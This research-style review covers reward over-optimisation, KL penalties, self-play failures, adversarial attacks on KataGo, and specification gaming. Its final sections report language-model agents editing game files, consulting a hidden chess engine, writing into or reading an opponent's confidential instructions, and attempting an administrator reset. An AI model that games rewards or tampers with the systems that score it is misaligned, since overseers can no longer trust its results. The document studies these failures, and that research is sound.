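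Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Their proof assumes normally distributed rewards, and the predicted dependence on M fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons well. Data buys progress slowly: if the formula holds that far, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 41%. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do damage. In a closed loop, M is fixed while the system keeps moving.

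More recent models show the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with a weaker model grading each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model that wasn't used in training graded answers to a separate set of questions. The scores it gave peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell 21.5 points from their peak. The stronger judge can make mistakes, but a constant bias would raise or lower all its scores equally, so it wouldn't explain the decline. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the science decline to 16.4 points.

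### What a KL penalty does

The usual safeguard is to charge the model for moving. Training then maximises

E[R] − β × KL,

where R is the proxy reward and β (a different quantity from the β in Gao's curves) sets the price of leaving the starting model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(R/β) and rescales, so a high β keeps the model's outputs close to what they were.

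The argument for the penalty is that a reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from. Kwa and colleagues partly support this. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the best policy under the penalty can reach any level of quality as β falls. But in Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score at a given KL distance was the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

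Heavy-tailed errors can make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose a model produces a worthless output once in a trillion answers, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of a million. If training raises its frequency to one in 10,000, the average reward goes up by 100. The KL divergence is roughly α log(α/q), where α is the new frequency and q the old one, which comes to less than 0.002. For almost any β, the resulting penalty is much smaller than the gain in reward. The other 9,999 answers are the same as before, so users don't benefit from the higher reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. This is impossible with light tails, because extreme scores are so improbable that making them common requires too large a KL divergence.

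This problem may be less serious in practice, because the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, and using the best one 1% of the time would have raised KL by 13.35 units and reward by less than 0.03 points. They add that training may not reach the policies in their proof even when such policies exist. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, had to create heavy tails by raising reward scores to powers of up to 10. They propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a rare output common much more heavily, and it gave steadier results under these artificial rewards.

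The heavy-tail result is best read as a limit on what the penalty guarantees, and there is little evidence so far that it describes everyday failures. Capping the reward rules out heavy-tail failures, but quality still fell in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where the score could never exceed 100%.

### What self-play adds

In most of these experiments, a single policy trained against a fixed proxy while someone outside watched. Self-play makes the problem harder in each of these respects.

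Training changes the answers that the proxy has to score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a reward model that can't represent human preferences perfectly. The version that best fits the starting policy's answers is generally not the best fit for later answers, and even unlimited data from the starting policy wouldn't correct this. Developers can collect new human judgements if people are available, but a closed loop has only its own judgements to retrain on. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining the reward model on updated feedback tends to reduce over-optimisation from round to round, with diminishing gains.

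Self-training often runs in rounds, each starting from the model the last one produced. If the KL penalty is also reset to measure distance from that newer model, training can move further from the original model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that, in theory, k rounds with such resets lead to the same optimum as one round with a penalty k times weaker. But in its experiments, true reward was higher with resets than without, so a weaker penalty isn't always harmful.

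Adding a second role that proposes tasks can lead training to more of the reward's errors. Suppose a judge scores answers correctly on 99% of tasks. A solver that receives random tasks rarely sees the other 1%. But if a proposer gets more reward when the judge gives high scores, training can push it towards those tasks until they make up most of the curriculum. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that pairs of generators and checkers tend to slide into "tacit cooperation" of this kind. The danger should be smaller when one role gains what the other loses, as in a board game, though both roles can still be trained on the same faulty scores.

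The peaks in these curves show when training should have stopped, but they are visible only because someone measured quality with a standard that training didn't use. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose training reward held at 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), self-play raised a judge's pass rate from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. *EvalStop* (2026) tested whether a plateau in training loss could signal when to stop. The plateau caught only 38.3% of the runs that were hacking their reward and wrongly stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. A detector that used outside evaluations wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of its alarms were correct.

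A designer can still fix a stopping point in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which strongly optimising a fixed, misspecified objective ends in catastrophe, while limiting the agent's capability by the right amount leads to good outcomes. But people mostly use self-play to push capability past such limits, and choosing the right limit requires knowing how the objective is wrong, which the self-play loop doesn't show.

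### Does the proxy have to be right everywhere?

The counterargument is that a proxy only has to rank correctly the policies that training can reach. The bird that learned from an exploration reward did very well, even though that reward misranked lifetimes that no bird trained on it would live.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy trained on the proxy stays close to one trained on the true reward if the two rewards differ only on a set of outputs that is very improbable at the start. This is because an output's effect on training is proportional to its probability. Some errors even help. If a model often writes mediocre answers and seldom excellent ones, training on an accurate reward can leave it writing mediocre answers for a very long time, and scoring those answers too low moves it away from them sooner.

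The proofs cover a simplified model with one prompt, and their guarantee holds only for a limited length of training. The initial probability of the misjudged outputs has to be below a bound that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. This may leave a comfortable margin in a short run, but it soon leaves none in a loop meant to run indefinitely.

A proxy reward can also mislead training even when it ranks individual answers correctly. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 100. A policy that gives the best answer 5% of the time and the worst answer otherwise averages 5 on the proxy but 0.1 in true value, while a policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1 on both. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers does no harm here, but reinforcement learning on the average proxy score can favor the worse policy.

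*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a more usable condition for a common form of self-training, in which a model imitates those of its own attempts that the proxy counts as successes. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average, measured by either the proxy or the true reward. In any given situation, a round of imitation improves the policy if the two advantages correlate positively across the actions the current policy takes, and worsens it if they correlate negatively. This condition is far weaker than unhackability, and many crude proxies will meet it at the start of training. But each update to the policy can change the correlation, and measuring it again requires the true reward.

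## Is winning the game the outcome people wanted?

If people want a chess program that wins, the reward can match what they want, because the rules define winning exactly. A program that earns more reward has won more games, so there is no gap between the proxy and the true reward for it to exploit. Self-play should be most trustworthy here, and theory partly supports that.

### The minimax guarantee

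A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. Let R(π, σ) be the average result for a player who uses strategy π against an opponent who uses σ, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A cautious player can judge each strategy by its result against the opponent that is worst for it, and choose the strategy whose worst case is best. That worst case has the value

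v = max_π min_σ R(π, σ).

In a balanced game v is 0, so a player with this minimax strategy won't lose on average against any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that principled self-play algorithms converge to such a strategy. With enough memory and computing power, these algorithms could in principle solve any finite game of this kind.

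Self-play can work without human games because the player's opponent is a copy of itself, rewarded for finding the player's worst weaknesses. Fixing them moves the player towards the minimax strategy. That strategy is safe against every opponent, so the habits of human opponents don't matter.

AlphaZero showed how strong a program can become by training on an exact score. Its network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. A tree search uses these estimates to examine possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search favoured and to predict the actual winner. AlphaZero began by playing random moves. After training, it won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs. But chess and Go have far too many positions for anyone to compute a minimax strategy, so AlphaZero lacks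 the guarantee that such a strategy would provide.

### Training against the latest copy

Self-play can return to an earlier strategy even when the score is perfect. If a rock-paper-scissors player always chooses rock, and each new version trains to beat the one before it, the second version chooses paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, yet the fourth is identical to the first. This kind of training never settles on the minimax strategy, which is to choose randomly among the three moves with equal probability.

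Training against the whole history works better. After one round of rock and one of paper, the best reply is still paper, which beats rock and ties with paper, whereas scissors would lose to rock and beat paper. The player therefore stays with paper for a while before switching to scissors. Its cycles grow longer, and the share of each move over the whole history approaches a third. The guarantee applies to this average of past strategies, and the latest version may still be easy to beat.

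Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that such cycles become rarer in real games as players improve. Wang and colleagues tested this argument on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

The adversary was a second program trained only to beat KataGo. It started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. During its search, it could run KataGo's network to predict the replies, as anyone with a copy of the program can. Its opponent was made stronger in stages, first by using later versions of KataGo and then by giving it more search.

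The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo with search turned off, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo trained with, a player gets no points for an area that still contains stray enemy stones. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them, so one could fairly object that the adversary won on a technicality. Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing in such positions and repeated the attack.

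The second adversary beat KataGo on the board. KataGo badly misjudges the safety of large groups of its own stones that form a ring. The adversary gets KataGo to build such a group and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

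The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. This is another rock-paper-scissors cycle, at a level of play where such cycles were supposed to have disappeared.

Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though a player this weak should have won none. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the same method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

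### Three years of repairs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 steps.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. In one, an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the old design had caused the misjudgement of large rings, the new one might have avoided it. For each defence, the researchers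 trained new adversaries against the finished program. The table also includes a result at high search from their summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 27% |
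| KataGo, May 2024, positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rows don't form a trend, but each defence failed against an adversary that had time to train against it. The defences did make attacks harder. One of the new adversaries that beat the nine-round defender at low search won only 4% of games at 4,096 search steps. Most of the successful attacks still used rings. An exception was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then cannot recapture, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position.

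KataGo has since adopted its own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Fewer errors in ordinary fights wouldn't establish that the ring weakness is gone, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer played strongly and still had it.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. His win is little evidence about the ring attack. A Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), describes Shin avoiding fights and holding secure territory in the deciding game. He also had a two-stone head start, worth 18.5 points, and five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Observers had still expected him to lose, but the result is no reason to think people have caught up with KataGo on equal terms.

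### Feedback or coverage?

The reward was correct in every one of these games, because KataGo lost and the rules scored a loss. KataGo's training lacked the positions in which it loses, so this looks like a failure of coverage.

KataGo's training history supports that reading. A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, explains that self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups reasonably well, but rings turn up too rarely for the network to learn them. Another developer comment, on *Go has been un-solved*, reports that after a few tenths of a percent of games began from positions with rings, KataGo's evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Only the starting positions were different, and the reward stayed the same.

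The gift attack fits too. The repetition rule rarely changes the best move, and the developer found that KataGo's predictions in these positions were the same under every version of the rule.

Playing against a copy is a poor way to find such gaps because the copy has the same ones. If KataGo wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, it also wrongly evaluates attacking the ring as pointless, so neither side tries. This is consistent with the theory. One convergence result that Bakhtin and colleagues cite, for a method related to theirs, assumes that training visits every state infinitely often, which training can't come close to doing in Go, with its roughly 10¹⁷² possible states.

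This is arguably a feedback problem after all. Suppose version A wins 51% of ordinary games and loses every game with a ring, while version B wins 50% of ordinary games and every game with a ring. If rings appear in fewer than about 1% of self-play games, average results rank A above B. That ranking is wrong if the observer wants a program that no opponent can reliably beat, even though each game is scored correctly.

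But Go doesn't force a choice between A and B. Tseng and colleagues note that Go involves no fundamental trade-off between playing well normally and resisting attacks, and a program could in principle win 51% of the ordinary games and all the ring games. So the coverage diagnosis seems better, though adding examples takes a lot of computing power. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. The nine-round defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and learned to beat it, but remained vulnerable to slightly different rings that human players find no harder to handle. Rings vary in size, in what they surround and in the state of their neighbours, and there are too many combinations to list.

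### When the other player is a partner

Cooperation creates a problem that better coverage of the game wouldn't solve. Suppose two partners have five signals and need to express five meanings. They can pair signals with meanings in 5! = 120 ways, and any pairing works perfectly as long as both partners use it. Self-play settles on one of the 120, and the agent and its copy understand each other every time. If people use one particular pairing, an agent that settled on a pairing at random will understand, on average, one of their five signals.

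More training can't help, because the score is already at its maximum. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that, in cooperation generally, self-play cannot discover which of many equally good conventions people use, even with infinite computing power. The reward passes the ranking test for aligned feedback, because all 120 pairings get the same score, but it contains no information about which convention a human partner uses. If an alien code were slightly more efficient than the human one, the reward would fail the ranking test too, because it would score the alien code higher.

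Hanabi, a cooperative card game, has become a standard test of this. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. A hint that a card is red might mean "play it now" to one group of players and "keep it" to another. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents from plain self-play did badly with people or human-like partners. Some researchers have designed training methods that discourage arbitrary conventions. In 2021, Siu and colleagues paired people with an agent trained this way and with a simpler rule-based agent. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner, so even a score earned with real people can leave out part of what they want from a teammate.

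Diplomacy mixes cooperation with rivalry. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all move at once. A unit can support another player's unit, and a player who gets no help rarely wins. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. One player's gain is still a loss to the others, but the minimax guarantee covers only two players. With seven, a player can follow a sound strategy and lose because nobody recognises its offers of help.

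An agent called DORA learned Diplomacy by self-play, without any human games. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version. In the full game, it did well with copies of itself but poorly with other players.

### Staying close to human play

Bakhtin and colleagues found that training a network to imitate moves from human games before improving it by self-play helped only a little. The agent's play moved away from human play as training went on, because the reward did not favor human-like moves.

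Their agent Diplodocus keeps the human games in the objective throughout. Each player in the simulated games maximises

expected game value − λ × KL(π‖τ),

where π is the player's policy, τ is the fixed imitation policy, and λ sets the price of departing from it. This is the usual KL penalty with human play as the starting point, so once the calculation settles, the policy multiplies each move's probability under τ by e^(value/λ) and rescales.

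Suppose move A is worth 0.30 and people choose it 1% of the time, while move B is worth 0.25 and people choose it 99% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the policy picks A about 2% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it picks A about 60% of the time, and with λ = 0.0001, it picks A practically always.

To predict the other players' moves, Diplodocus models them as a mixture of types, with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 after the first turn. It chooses its own moves with the lowest λ. It therefore predicts that others will play roughly as people do, while it searches for the strongest reply.

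Bakhtin and colleagues first compared agents in games against a mixed group of other programs. They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each. With seven players, an even share of the score would be about 14.3%.

| Agent | Use of human games | Score against programs | Score against people |
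|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | As a starting point | 15% | Did not play |
| BRBot | Trained to beat imitations of people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout, weaker for some types | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout, stronger | 28% | 27% |

Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first, Diplodocus-Low third and DORA 32nd on a rating that adjusts for the strength of opponents. The scores against people have standard errors of three or four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues accept that these results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. Three expert players who judged the games without knowing which agent was which also picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest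 and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Although no person corrected Diplodocus during training, its knowledge of human conventions came from games that people had already played.

### Agents that stopped using English

In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to bargain through conversation over a few objects, such as books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the objects and earned points for what it got. The agents first learned to imitate conversations between people and then practised on each other to get better deals.

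When both agents kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language. The reward depended on the value of the deal, so a garbled sentence that the other agent understood earned the same reward as a grammatical one. To prevent this drift, Lewis and colleagues kept one agent fixed as an imitator of people, so that the learner had to remain intelligible to it. They also mixed further training on human conversations into the learner's practice.

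People also wanted the messages to be in English, but the score did not reward that. The same drift away from English can happen whenever two copies of a language model exchange messages and only the final result earns reward.

### Playing games to learn to reason

Sometimes people use a game only to improve a model at something else. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker) and a simple trading game against themselves. Rewards of 1, 0 or −1 came from the rules at the end of each game. The researchers wanted better general reasoning, which they measured with eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge that were not used in training.

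| Model | Before | After imitating 25,000 games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The middle column shows models that copied games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, instead of playing their own. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, so one very small game was enough for most of its gain.

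Liu and colleagues propose that games teach habits of thought that also work elsewhere. They used GPT-4.1 to look for three such habits in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which makes sense because fewer mathematics problems call for it.

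They also argue that it matters that the opponent keeps improving. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning gains levelled off, apparently because it had found weaknesses in that opponent to exploit. In self-play, the model won between 50% and 52% of games against its own recent versions throughout training, so the games stayed challenging. Performance collapsed when the model trained against random opponents, which counts against the idea that almost any reward would have produced the gains.

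Part of the gain probably also came from practice in writing out reasoning and finishing with a usable answer. Base models, which have not been through the later training that turns a model into an assistant or a specialist reasoner, may already have much of the ability and mainly need this practice. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models that had been through later training gained 2 points or less. Imitation gave the smallest Qwen model more than half of the gain that self-play did, so a good part of the benefit didn't depend on competition. Self-play still did better than imitation on average for all five models, including the DeepSeek model, which imitation made worse.

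A model trained to win can also stop reasoning. In self-play, one model plays both sides, and one side may have an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the reward for each role in each game, and train on the reward minus that average. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 instead of 1, and a loss as −1.4 instead of −1. Without this correction, the updates became erratic and the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. It answered with bare moves, and its benchmark average fell from 44% to 40%. The game score never rewarded reasoning itself, so it did not directly push the model to start reasoning again.

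Even with the correction, the benefit depends on the games being hard enough to require thought. Tic-tac-toe is a draw if both sides play well, and a model that had memorised the right replies could keep drawing without reasoning. Liu and colleagues stopped after 400 steps, a limit they had set by checking when training levelled off.

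## How have game-playing agents exploited flaws in their scores and simulators?

In Go, the rules that determine the reward are also the rules people care about. In many video games, the running score is only loosely related to the point of the game, and the game world is a computer program that may contain bugs. Agents have exploited both the scores and the bugs. Language models have more ways to exploit a game, because they can sometimes access the files and programs that determine its result.

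### Points instead of a finish line

Most people would say the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for completing the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on those points. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

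OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent scored higher than people, although anyone watching could see that the boat wasn't racing.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, discuss the boat alongside other cases from DeepMind's catalogue, which then held about 60 examples. They blame poor reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to a distant goal. Shaping can be made safe. Let Φ(s) be a measure of how far round the course the boat is in state s, and let the bonus for moving from s to s′ be

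Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

(With discounting, the first term is γΦ(s′).) A boat that circles the lagoon back to its starting point loses as much reward as it gained, whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every lap.

This repair works only if the designer knows that the goal is progress round the course and thinks to write that down. The game's own designers had little reason to do so, since most human players already want to win the race.

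### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

The best-known case involving self-play, which the boat did not use, is a game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a physics simulator with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders got 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Neither team received a reward during the first 40% of each game, when the seekers could not move and the hiders could prepare. Agents received no reward for using objects.

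All the agents used the same network weights, so each played with and against copies of itself. Over hundreds of millions of games, each side's improvement gave the other a new problem.

| Games so far (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers push a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
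| 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

With the standard settings, the agents took 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion frames, and 34 hours of computing to reach the stage of locking the ramps. Runs that used much smaller batches of data for each update never reached that stage.

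Baker and colleagues had expected no further strategies once the ramps were locked. But seekers could still climb a locked ramp, and they learned to bring a box up to one, step across onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the researchers had programmed agents to move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground, and anything an agent held moved with it. An agent standing on a box and holding it could therefore move both.

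The agents found other errors in the physics. Packt Hub, a technology site, lists several from OpenAI's announcement. Hiders removed ramps from the play area by exploiting the way the simulator handled contact between objects. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle would launch them into the air. In rare cases, hiders picked up a box and kept running, unless the researchers penalised them for leaving the area. The published reward includes a penalty of −10 for going too far outside. OpenAI adds that agents "quite often" find some unintended way to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

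Whether box surfing is a flaw depends on what people wanted from the agents. The seekers won under the rules they had, and they discovered surfing on their own, just as their opponents discovered how to build a shelter. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar comparison between a robot arm that flipped a block over instead of stacking it and a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts. Both were unexpected ways to earn reward, and Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective test that separates the good surprises from the bad ones. Surfing is clever play if people only wanted agents that win this simulated game. But Baker and colleagues hoped for skills that would be useful in the physical world, where nobody can move a box by standing on it and pushing themselves.

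### Crashing the opponent

An older case comes from a 1997 contest between programs playing tic-tac-toe on a board without edges. One player, evolved by mutation and selection, won many games by requesting a move enormously far away. Its opponents tried to extend their record of the board to include that location, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this case in a collection of stories from researchers who evolve programs.

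The programs were meant to play tic-tac-toe well and were scored on wins. Winning was the right goal, unlike what the boat was scored on, but the mistake was to assume that a program could win only by playing well. The catalogue also includes a single-player example, in which an agent playing the Atari game Q*bert found a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it millions of points.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases matter outside simulators. A designer can't list every assumption behind a task, and a real traffic-control system might have software bugs or security holes that a capable agent could find.

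### Language models that reach behind the board

A language model agent often has access to a command line, and the game it is playing may be a set of files on the same machine. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues reported that reasoning models facing a strong chess engine sometimes tampered with the game's files instead of trying to outplay the engine. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) gave three reasoning models a similar choice, but only in text. He described a tic-tac-toe position and the files that held the board, the rules and the opponent's program, then asked each model for its next action. The opponent had two ways to complete a line and the model could block only one, so every legal move led to a loss.

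The models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. None of them proposed editing a file when they had no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a task). With a plain instruction to win, one model proposed it in 6% of runs and the others never did. When the prompt said that they always found a creative way to win, the three models chose to edit files in 63% to 81% of runs, most often to change the board. Malmqvist's headline rates for each model, from 17.5% to 37.1%, are averages over six prompts and would change with a different set of prompts. The models also had no real game to tamper with, so the results show only what they said they would do.

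*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in working environments. In one experiment, which repeated another group's test, a model played chess against a strong engine while a second engine was reachable on the same computer. The researchers counted any request to the second engine during the game as cheating. In the original prompt, the stated aim was to measure the model's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", and GPT-6 Astra cheated in 90% of 20 games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the researchers changed only that sentence, to refer to chess ability "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%.

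No language model can beat a top engine on its own, so the models could arguably conclude from the first prompt that using an engine was part of the task. Some of the apparent cheating is probably confusion about what the user wants, but not all of it can be. In Phan and colleagues' own chess and Go games, each model started from a favourable position against another model, and cheating rates still ranged from 0% to 100% across nine models. Adding "Don't cheat!" eliminated cheating in chess for two of the four models they retested, but another still cheated in 87% of games.

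Asking an engine for moves is ordinary cheating that doesn't change the board or the score. It is only a step towards what Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering, where an agent interferes with whatever stores or computes its reward. Malmqvist's edited board comes closer, as does an exploit that Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted in eight two-player text games. The exploit let a model write to a file whose contents then appeared in its opponent's instructions. Across 12 models, models did this in 3.8% of three-game sessions. They read the opponent's confidential instructions, which takes less meddling, in 17.5%.

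### What an opponent's pressure does

Self-play makes simulator flaws more dangerous than they would be for an agent training alone, because as opponents improve, they block the ordinary ways to win, and any trick that still works becomes more valuable. In hide-and-seek, seekers gained little from box surfing while they could still carry a ramp to the shelter. Once the hiders had locked the ramps away, box surfing was one of the few ways to get in.

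Self-play also provides some resistance to exploits. The hiders learned to lock the boxes so that the seekers couldn't surf on them, whereas an agent training alone would have had no opponent to stop it. But locking the boxes left the flaw in the simulator, and both sides kept training for a contest that exists nowhere else. An exploit that players can't defend against within the game, such as one that crashes the other player, would be harder to contain.

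It should be even worse if agents can change the result of the game. Suppose an agent plays a copy of equal strength, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Playing fairly earns 0 on average, and a trick that always wins earns 1, so training strongly favours the trick. The copy then learns it too, and the average returns to 0. The win rate stays near one half whether the agents are improving at the game or at exploiting its flaws.

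When the flaw is a score that omits the goal, an opponent may make the problem better or worse. If the only reward in CoastRunners were for finishing before another boat, a boat that went in circles would lose to one that raced. But if the reward were for having more points than the other boat, two copies would compete for the lagoon.

Much of this is inference, because none of these experiments compares the same game with and without self-play and counts the exploits. The nearest evidence comes from Roth and colleagues, who made three single-player puzzles harder in steps and found that most models used planted exploits more often as the difficulty rose. Self-play keeps a game difficult by design. But when Roth and colleagues told models in two-player games that the opponent was very weak or cutting-edge, it made hardly any difference. Being told about an opponent is a much weaker influence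 than losing to one millions of times, so this result doesn't count for much against the argument.

There is better evidence that training on rewards matters. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Across eight non-game settings, the later model in each pair exploited the task between 32% and 170% more often than the earlier one. Part of the increase may reflect greater competence, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

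### How often it happens, and who notices

The older cases can't be used to estimate how often reward hacking happens, because people don't submit stories about agents that behaved as intended. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32. DeepMind's catalogue grew out of existing lists and contributions from other researchers. These collections show that reward hacking happens in many kinds of system and help researchers work out why, but they don't record the total number of agents trained.

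Newer benchmarks measure how often models exploit flaws. Roth and colleagues found that, across 21 games, models used at least one exploit in 17.2% of sessions on average. But the researchers had planted the exploits, so the figure measures how often models take an opportunity, not how often real training environments contain such flaws. Even the rate at which models take opportunities is unstable, as the one-sentence change to the chess prompt showed.

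*CausalGame* (2026) tested whether agents could work out hidden causes by experiment, but the simulator's interface seems to have unintentionally leaked the scenario's name. The 13 affected models repeated that name in their final reports in 20% to 62% of trials. After a failed attempt, agents in some sessions also tried to reset the game through an administrator's route.

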